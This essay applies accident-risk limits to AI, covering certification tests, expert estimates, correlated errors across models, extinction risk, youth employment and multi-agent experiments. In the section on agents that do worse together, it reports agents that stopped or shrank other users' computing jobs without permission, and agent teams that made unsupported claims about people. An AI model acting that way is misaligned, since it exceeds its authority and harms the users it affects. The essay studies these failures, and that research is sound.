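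In a hypothetical test, the wrong answer might have an average score of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and cause a mistake if its score reached 0.50. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average, so a bell curve puts the probability of reaching it at about 1 in 3.5 million. A thousand copies would be enough to fit the curve, but not to show whether it is accurate that far from the average. Similarly, tumours in rats cannot show whether cancer risk follows a straight line down to tiny doses.

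Levy and Perl report good results where they could check the method. For a language model facing random typing errors, its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures. An error of that size, equal to 1,700 in a million, is small enough to distinguish a 6% failure rate from a 7% one but too large to distinguish one in a million from one in a thousand.

Their main example is an automatic braking system that must fail no more than once in a billion hours. They call it a proof of concept, and they did not certify a real system. To combine results from many pictures, they use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a cautious upper limit on the error. At the 99% confidence they mention, it requires:

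*n* = ln(100) ÷ (2 × 0.000000001²) ≈ 2.3 billion billion pictures

A computer that tested a million pictures a second would need about 73,000 years to finish. The authors acknowledge that the formula is very conservative. A developer could not use it for a limit anywhere near this strict.

The method is also poorly suited to language models. Their scores often don't follow a bell curve when the input contains typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. Levy and Perl cite research in which small formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. This excludes most of the harms that company policies address, because the biological weapons attacks and cyberattacks in those policies are deliberate.

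The first stage is more useful than the test. A public authority must announce an acceptable failure rate before the developer produces any evidence, and Levy and Perl insist that neither engineers nor companies should choose the rate. A regulator could adopt this requirement for AI systems that read medical images, for example, and test them with the rule of three, since hospitals could supply a great many real cases.

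### Risk models and expert judgement

When engineers cannot test a disaster, such as a reactor meltdown, they break the path to harm into steps and estimate each one. The earlier calculation about a biological attack was a simple version of this method, with three inputs: the number of would-be attackers, how much the AI model helps each one, and the share who get past the safeguards. It gave a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 with safeguards.

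Suppose each input could be three times too high or too low. The true risk could then be anywhere from 1 in 740, far above the company's limit of 1 in 10,000, to 1 in 540,000, far below it. Reactor engineers face a similar problem, but they can look up how often a pump has failed. Nobody has comparable records of people who tried to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help.

A risk model can also leave out a route to harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The NRC's trial safety goals also left out sabotage, but engineers had at least studied many other reactor accidents.

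Where data are missing, analysts can ask experts for probabilities and combine the answers, but the method of combining them can matter more than the answers themselves. Suppose nine experts put the yearly risk of some disaster at 1 in a million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The ordinary average is about 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in a million, and the geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes the tenth root, is about 1 in 400,000. Experts on AI catastrophes can't learn from their mistakes the way weather forecasters do, by finding out the next day whether it rained, so nobody knows which estimate to trust.

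Companies often avoid these difficulties by describing risk in words instead of numbers. Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the main claims in the August report use grades such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "low". In that report the company raised its rating for the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This was candid, and words may be more honest than a number that nobody can support. But one reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and neither could tell from the new rating whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

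In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed that argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found significant weaknesses in the analysis and concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. This does not mean the risk was high, but experts who saw much of the same evidence were not persuaded by the company's estimate.

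A binding risk threshold could make such estimates worse because, as Koessler and colleagues warn, it would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low figures. Suppose a company's honest estimate of the attack risk was 4 in 10,000, four times its limit. If it lowered each of the three inputs by 40%, the estimate would fall to about 0.9 in 10,000 and the model would pass. Outsiders would struggle to prove that any of the inputs was wrong, and the people making the changes might not think they were being dishonest.

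Capability thresholds have a similar weakness, since a company can choose easy tests or try less hard to bring out what a model can do. But an outside tester can repeat a capability test and get a different result, while an opinion about the number of would-be attackers can only be compared with other opinions. This is a good reason to follow Koessler and colleagues and rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

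A regulator could reduce the incentive by prescribing the method and some of the inputs, as the FDA did for cancer risk. For example, it could require every developer to assume the same number of attackers. It could also choose and pay the evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assess, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Even then, a developer that could choose its evaluator could pick one likely to give a favourable result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit.

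## AI failures that harm many people together

Testing a chatbot on millions of conversations might show how often it gives dangerous advice, but not whether the resulting deaths would be spread over a year or all happen in the same week. That depends on how much of the risk to its users comes from a shared cause.

### Why many users meet the same error

A doctor who misremembers a drug dose endangers only her own patients, but a chatbot that has learned the wrong dose may repeat it in every hospital that uses it, because all its answers come from the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Updates also reach users at about the same time, so if a developer introduces a fault on Monday, 10 million people may be exposed to it by Tuesday. The developer can remove the fault just as quickly, whereas retraining thousands of doctors would take years.

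The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on the same few models, so a single fault could affect all of them. Models from different developers may also share weaknesses, partly because they learn from much of the same text. A hospital that buys a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

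Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that even without such a shock, sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall, although it is more accurate than anything each decision-maker could use alone. For example, if two employers judge applicants separately, the second may notice a good candidate whom the first missed. That is less likely if both use the same ranking.

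### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether different AI models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Developers may therefore be making their models more alike as they improve them.

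The questions themselves could cause some of this agreement. A tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models, and a mistake in the answer key would cause several correct models to be marked wrong on the same question. The same doubt applies to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), in which 37 older models all failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for wrong answers that many models tend to choose. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would coincide anyway. They also measured how differently the two models wrote, based on how much space was saved by compressing their text together. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs that wrote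 most alike scored 0.167 for shared failures on separate tests, and the pairs that wrote least alike scored 0.086. Choosing models that write differently might therefore roughly halve the shared failures beyond those expected by chance, but would not eliminate them.

Models also make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of the correlation comes from the method, though, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters,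 but the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

### When agreement does harm

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If each employer had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75^20) of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the employers had used the same model, 75% would have received none.

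Not all of those rejections are mistakes, since 20 perfect judges would also agree about who was unsuitable. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that monoculture makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022), systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often, but results were mixed for systems built on the same underlying model.

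Agreement among AI models can be useful when their shared answer is right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which put the value 25–30% too low. With only models trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow instructions.

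In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that pairs of more capable models traded more alike, even after accounting for their shared response to the asset's true value. Seven models are too few to be conclusive, but the result agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding in a much larger sample.

### The same individual risk with a much larger worst case

These studies measure how often models make mistakes together, mostly on tests. Nobody has measured the correlation between users' deaths, but a short calculation shows how much that correlation would matter.

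Let *n* be the number of users, *p* each user's chance of death in a year, and *r* the correlation between any two users' deaths. The expected number of deaths is *np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the yearly toll spreads around that number, is:

variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If the deaths are independent, *r* is 0 and the variance is *np*(1 − *p*). Otherwise, each user's risk is correlated with that of *n* − 1 others, so even a small *r* can have a large effect on the variance. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is measured in deaths.

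In every row of the table, a hypothetical model has 10 million users, each with a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, so 10 deaths are expected each year.

| Correlation (*r*) | Standard deviation, deaths a year | If one user dies, the chance that another particular user also dies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 2 in 1 million |
| 0.001 | 316 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | Certain |

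A correlation of only 0.001 between users' deaths could describe a model with 10 million users that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of receiving a faulty update that kills 1 in 1,000 of them. Nobody would die in 999 years out of 1,000, but about 10,000 people would die in the other year. The British limit for industrial accidents allows a yearly frequency of 0.01 divided by the number of deaths, and this model would exceed it by a factor of 1,000.

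The developer could reduce this danger by sending each update to 1% of users first. If the developer noticed the fault before sending the update to everyone else, about 100 people would die instead of 10,000. This would not help if the fault stayed hidden until everyone had the update.

Using several models helps only up to a point. Ross and colleagues apply the same formula to the average of many models' decisions. Adding more models cancels out their independent errors but leaves the correlated ones. In their trading test, even an unlimited number of models would have reduced the variance by only about half.

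### Extinction as an individual risk

If a single event would kill everyone, the correlation between people's deaths is 1 and each person's risk from the event equals its probability. A limit on individual risk therefore applies to extinction without adjustment.

Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone was ">10% within the next decade", in a post quoted by Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a yearly risk of:

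1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or slightly over 1%

Hubinger's estimate is one person's opinion, not a measured risk. It implies a yearly risk of death from AI more than 10,000 times HSE's negligible-risk cutoff of one in a million and about 100 times HSE's upper limit for the public. At that level, AI would roughly double the average person's yearly risk of death from all causes.

The risk is probably not constant. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said current risks are low. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Fortune (2026) reported that he thinks Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning it. A regulator who checked only the current year's risk might therefore approve every model until the dangerous one. A limit on the risk over the whole decade would avoid this. A risk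 of one in a million a year adds up to 1 in 100,000 over ten years, and the 10% estimate is 10,000 times that.

His estimate also covers AI from all developers, while HSE's limits apply to one plant at a time. If ten companies shared the risk equally, each would account for about 1 in 1,000 a year, still ten times HSE's upper limit for the public.

### Lower estimates and sceptics

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question had no time limit and included outcomes that might kill nobody, so the answers are hard to convert into a yearly risk of death. If the 5% referred only to extinction and were spread evenly over a century,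 the risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times HSE's upper limit for the public.

Such estimates can change quickly. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The median estimate moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The audience had chosen to attend, and none of the ten people who called themselves experts raised their estimate.

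Some critics reject the percentages. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Other critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). After months of talking to dozens of people inside the companies, the Axios reporters thought the insiders' fear sounded genuine.

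Gold and Shendruk are right that 10% is an opinion, but doubt about the number does not put the risk below one in a million. Suppose someone is 99% sure that AI cannot cause extinction and gives a 1% chance that the yearly risk is 1%. Their overall estimate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which is a hundred times the cutoff. To get below one in a million, they would have to give Hubinger's figure less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

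The same calculation would make almost any frightening claim look serious, including the nuclear threat in Smith's wallet example. It matters here only if there is some reason to give the claim at least a 1% chance. The developers' own concern is probably reason enough, although it is weak evidence for any particular figure.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he does not know how worried to be. He still thinks mathematicians should work on the problem, because reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. The same reduction would lower each living person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000.

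### Stretching accident limits to eight billion deaths

At this scale, societal-risk limits are far stricter than individual ones. The British line, 0.01 divided by the number of deaths, would allow an event that kills 8 billion people at a frequency of about 10^-12 a year, or once in 800 billion years. The steeper Dutch line, 0.001 divided by the square of the number of deaths, would allow it at about 10^-23 a year.

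In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) tried a similar extension after a dispute about whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. Some physicists had used astronomical evidence to show the chance was below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and called this bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The head of a panel at the physics laboratory CERN called this multiplication "absurd". Kent thought the true risk was probably zero, but objected to treating the bound alone as reassuring.

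Kent then looked for a stricter limit in British guidance on radioactive waste, under which operators were to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million a year. He took this as the highest acceptable risk for an accident that kills about five people. Extinction would kill about a billion times as many, so he divided by a billion and got a limit of 10^-15 a year.

The table compares these limits. All except the two from HSE are extrapolations far beyond the accidents that regulators had in mind.

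| Basis | Highest yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE's negligible-risk cutoff | 1 in 1 million |
| British line for industrial accidents | About 10^-12 |
| Kent, from radioactive waste | About 10^-15 |
| Kent, counting future generations | About 10^-22 |
| Dutch line for industrial accidents | About 10^-23 |

Kent's figure depends on how he read the guidance, which limited the risk to the people most exposed to a waste site. Applying that limit directly to each person would allow a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction, a billion times Kent's figure. The difference comes entirely from whether the limit covers only each individual's risk or also depends on how many people would die.

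Nobody could show that a technology meets the smallest of these limits. If a safety argument has even a one-in-a-million chance of containing a serious mistake, it cannot establish that a risk is as low as 10^-12, whatever figure its calculations produce. Kent made a similar point in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calling a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" for ruling out a global catastrophe. The natural risk of extinction from an asteroid would also fail the test. Kent puts it at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 billion a year, at least 800 times the British figure.

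The very small limits are therefore useless as tests, though they show how much stricter a rule becomes once it counts the number of deaths. For AI, the choice of limit makes little practical difference, because the estimates from Hubinger and from the median researcher, if spread over a century, are above even the loosest limit in the table.

People have used looser standards before. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe later suggested that Compton had invented the figure. Three in a million is a small risk for one person, but across the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, it meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

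### Future generations, benefits and rivals

An individual-risk limit counts only people who are alive to bear the risk, so it leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Kent assumed that 10 billion people could live on Earth at a time, for 100 years each, over the next billion years. That makes 10^17 lives, ten million times the 10 billion that would be lost at once, so he tightened his limit by the same factor, from 10^-15 to 10^-22.

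He admits that it is unclear who suffers this loss, since people who never exist cannot complain about it. Anyone who thinks the death of all humanity would be far worse than the death of almost all of it has to give this loss some weight. But a regulator can object to a 1% yearly risk without settling the question, because the danger to living people is reason enough.

A stronger objection is that AI might also save the people it endangers. Kent thought a similar objection about colliders was partly fair. He replied that benefits could justify taking a risk but could never show that the risk was negligible.

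Suppose advanced AI would cut everyone's average yearly risk of death from other causes from 1 in 100 to 0.9 in 100, a reduction of 1 in 1,000. Someone who cared only about surviving the year should then accept any yearly extinction risk from AI below 1 in 1,000, which is ten times HSE's upper limit for the public. HSE justifies that limit partly as a way to stop some people being sacrificed for others. This reason is weaker when the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit, as patients do with a medicine, although patients can refuse a medicine and nobody could opt out of extinction.

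Even on these generous assumptions, each person's expected loss from a 1% yearly extinction risk would be ten times their gain. The benefits would also go mainly to the old and the ill, who are most likely to die of other causes. A healthy child would gain much less and could lose 70 years or more.

Governments could also delay AI instead of giving it up. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would reduce each person's chance of being saved by about one percentage point. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than that, which is a tenth of Hubinger's estimate. Whether it would do so depends on how much safety research could achieve in that time, which nobody knows.

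Not building AI might be dangerous too, if AI could prevent other catastrophes. This argument is weak for asteroids, because an AI with even a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing extinction would be at least 100 times as dangerous as the asteroids it stopped. The argument is stronger for pandemics and nuclear war, which are much more likely, but AI could also increase those risks.

Anthropic's argument that less careful rivals would carry on if it paused relies on marginal risk, the risk that a company's own models add to what would happen anyway. Five developers might together create a 10% risk of extinction over a decade, which would fall only to 9.9% if any one of them stopped, because the others would carry on. Each could truthfully say that it adds 0.1 percentage points, or about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is at HSE's upper limit for the public, even though the whole 10% would disappear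 if all five stopped.

Limiting each developer's marginal risk would therefore miss most of the danger, as happened when each town ignored its own share of the solvent deaths. Limiting the total risk would require governments to act together, including those of the United States and China. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a coordinated way of slowing risky jumps in capability, according to Scribner. But in September, the United States still had no mandatory national rules for AI companies.

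## AI harms that build up across society

A limit on individual risk can apply to extinction because a single event would kill everyone. Many of the harms people expect from AI involve no such event. Suppose fake recordings become so common that juries stop believing genuine ones. No single fake causes this, and each developer whose models made some of the fakes may have contributed very little. A woman whose real recording of an assault fails to convince a jury has been harmed, but nobody can attribute that harm to a particular fake or developer.

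This is a systemic harm, meaning damage to shared institutions or conditions that builds up from many sources and cannot be fully divided into separate injuries. Correlated harm can be divided this way. If a faulty update kills thousands of a chatbot's users, investigators can find out when it happened, what caused it and who died. Systemic harm is also more than the sum of small risks to separate people, which radiation regulators calculate as collective dose. For example, when courts lose a reliable kind of evidence, even people who never go to court lose some protection.

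The EU AI Act uses the similar term "systemic risk" to mean a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread through products built on the models. Every signatory to the Code of Practice has to assess four such risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A single terrorist attack planned with an advanced model would therefore fall under the legal term without being a systemic harm. Thousands of less capable models could cause a systemic harm by filling the courts with fakes, even if none of them came near the Act's compute threshold.

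### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The possible systemic harm that economists have studied most closely is lost employment among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll records to compare jobs whose tasks AI can do with jobs it affects less. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job loss across the economy.

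The 19% is the gap in employment between the exposed and less exposed jobs, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed jobs had about 89 at the end and the others had about 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of the gap is growth in the less exposed jobs that the exposed jobs did not have.

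Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the pattern without claiming that AI caused it. The evidence for AI as a cause is that the declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, and that the gap remains after excluding technology firms. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed in response to an earlier version of the research, which put the decline at 16%, though they agreed that young people in these fields were having a hard time.

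*Generative AI*, by the French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, also reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. By March 2026, hires of people aged 21 to 29 were down 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. This amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. But young employees in those occupations were also leaving permanent jobs less often, and firms that used AI intensively had total employment much like that of other firms.

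The Canadian evidence gives less reason to suspect AI. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI, but could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. However, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people found it harder than before to get highly exposed jobs, while people already in those jobs were no more likely than other workers to lose or leave them.

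These studies conflict partly because they count different things. If a firm hires fewer graduates and fewer of its staff leave, a study of hiring will find a large change, while a study of total employment may find none. The American, French and Bank of Canada results all suggest that the difficulty is in getting hired, but none of them establishes that AI is the cause. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect, partly because few firms have adopted AI.

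Even if a regulator could prove that AI caused a harm, it would not know how much of the harm to assign to one developer. Suppose AI caused the whole French shortfall of 75,000 hires, and four developers had equal shares of the market. Dividing by market share makes each responsible for 18,750. But if one developer had never sold a model in France, its customers would probably have used the other three, and hiring might have been almost the same. Judged by the difference it made, each developer is responsible for almost none of the shortfall. Employers also chose how to use the models, and no applicant can show that she would have got a particular job.

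Counting applicants would also miss a possible later shortage of experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had grown among experienced workers in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and mentoring. A firm that stops hiring beginners can still recruit experienced people whom other firms have trained. If most firms do this, there may be too few experienced people in ten years, even though each firm made a sensible decision.

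### AI agents that do worse together

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user on their own, can produce a similar result within hours. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when people's agents compete for something they share. It used 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five advanced models in each. Every scenario compared a single coordinator acting for all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages.

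The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with teams that could exchange messages.

| What the users shared | What the researchers scored | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of changes made by the deadline, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
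| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a request, such as eating early because of a medicine. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Team members nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent often had not received it when it paid.

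Many of the agents' actions would look harmless in isolation. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16. Other agents plainly misbehaved. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. In the personal assistant setting, more than half of the Claude teams made at least one unsupported claim about a person, though Opus 5 itself judged the claims and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human ones.

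Simple changes worked very well. When the researchers told the clinic's agents not to put off urgent patients by offering alternatives, along with two other instructions, Opus 5's teams succeeded 95.3% of the time, well above the coordinator's original score. In the personal assistant setting, the researchers reran failed attempts with a check that stopped an agent from paying until it had read its messages. The Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

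The clinic or the ordering platform could make these changes more easily than the company that trained the model, which may not know whose agents will interact. The experiments do not show how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers designed the scenarios to create conflict. If one coordinator replaced all the agents, a single fault could affect every user.

Another experiment shows why testing agents one at a time is not enough for a regulator. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine chose where to send a request, and the group could complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's instructions included an arbitrary number. Two conditions used exactly the same set of instructions but distributed them differently, so that all members of a group got the same number in one condition and different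 numbers in the other. OpenAI's Sol model chose the main resource almost equally often in both, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Yet no group with a shared number completed all eight jobs, while nine of the 24 groups with different numbers did.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a related traffic problem. Agents that all received the same warning kept avoiding a road even when it was the better choice, while people spread out more. The paper attributes this to similar models reacting to shared information and recommends testing whole populations of agents.

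### How severe experts think societal harms could be

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may change their answers after reading one another's reasons. For the risks they knew about, the experts estimated how likely each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, was by late 2030. They gave one set of estimates assuming business as usual and another assuming cost-effective precautions.

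The experts rated several societal risks about as severe as AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. On a scale from 1 to 5, if the world carries on as usual, weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49, competition between developers 3.49, concentration of power 3.47 and false information 3.44. The average probability of catastrophe was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for concentration of power and 13% for false information. With precautions, the probability fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, but it was still 11% for concentration of power and 11% for inequality and unemployment. Company safety policies mostly set thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks and none for the societal risks.

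Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. Their definition of "catastrophic" weakens this comparison because it covers very different outcomes: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. At $6 million per death, the figure Adler uses, a million deaths would be worth $6 trillion, 60 times the financial threshold. An expert who gave unemployment an 11% chance of being catastrophic may have been thinking only of financial losses.

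The percentages are also opinions, from experts who may be inclined to take the risks in their own specialities seriously. Forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse catastrophe that kills 800 million people. The study is less reliable for any particular probability than for showing that experts consider societal harms comparable in severity to the more familiar dangers. It also can't be used to set a limit for one developer, because each estimate covers AI from all developers.

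### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Developers often deal with shared harms by looking only at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as the risk with existing models. This approach is appealing for release decisions because withholding a model does little good if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, but the result depends heavily on the baseline.

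OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses both a fixed baseline and one that can move. To decide whether a model gives novices dangerous help with biological weapons, the company compares it with the tools available in 2021. But the framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, so the baseline can shift with the practices of the least careful developer. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

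European railway engineers have a similar rule, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. This makes sense for trains because people have already accepted the risk of the old system, and the new one usually replaces it. If every replacement is at least as safe as its predecessor, and traffic stays the same, total risk cannot rise.

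New AI models often add to the models already in use instead of replacing them. A developer can withdraw an old model from its own website, but it can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded. Use can also grow much faster than safety improves. If a new model is 20% less likely to give dangerous advice in each conversation but people use it ten times as much, the total harm is eight times as high (0.8 × 10).

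A hypothetical calculation shows how small additions escape notice. Suppose that 20 developers each release six models a year, and that a regulator allows any release that adds less than one in a million to the average person's yearly risk of death. Each model adds 0.9 in a million to the risk from everything released before it. After a year, the total is:

20 × 6 × 0.9 = 108 in a million, or about 1 in 9,300

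That is above HSE's upper limit for the public of 1 in 10,000, but all 120 releases passed.

The sum is correct only if each model adds its full risk to the total. If all the models help the same few criminals in the same way, the last hundred may add very little, and the total will be much lower. It could be higher if criminals can combine the models. A regulator could find out by comparing the risk after each release with the risk on a fixed date, instead of with the risk after the previous release. In this example, the total would pass one in a million with the second model, when it reached 1.8 in a million. But the regulator would have to decide whether to stop the second developer, whose model was no more dangerous than the first.

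### Caps, indicators and stress tests

One solution to that problem is to cap the total and give each developer a share. The United States has used this approach to reduce acid rain since the 1990s, by limiting the total sulphur dioxide from power stations and letting their owners trade permits. Inspectors could measure the gas from each chimney, and a tonne from one plant did roughly the same harm as a tonne from another.

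A regulator could cap AI developers' electricity use in the same way, or the number of requests that agents send to a clinic. Most systemic harms, such as distrust, have no such unit. Regulators can count compute, but it is a poor guide to what people do with it. Allocating the permits would also be contentious. A cap of 10 in a million on the hypothetical industry would allow only 11 of the 120 releases. Giving permits to the first 11 would encourage developers to rush, and auctioning them would favour the richest. A developer in another country could also ignore the cap.

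Indicators require less precision. A government chooses something it can measure regularly and decides in advance what it will do when the figure passes a set level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now publish monthly updates of their employment figures, so a government could, for example, promise to subsidise entry-level jobs whenever the gap for young workers exceeded 15%. Subsidies would help whether or not AI had caused the gap, so the government could introduce them without first establishing the cause, which it would need to do before fining a developer or restricting a model.

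The trigger would still depend on a contested number. Accounting for education reduces the American gap, so a company could ask why the government used the larger figure. Indicators also measure damage after it has begun. That may be acceptable for hiring, which can recover, but if a government waits for an indicator to show that power has become concentrated, the people it needs to restrain may already be able to overrule it.

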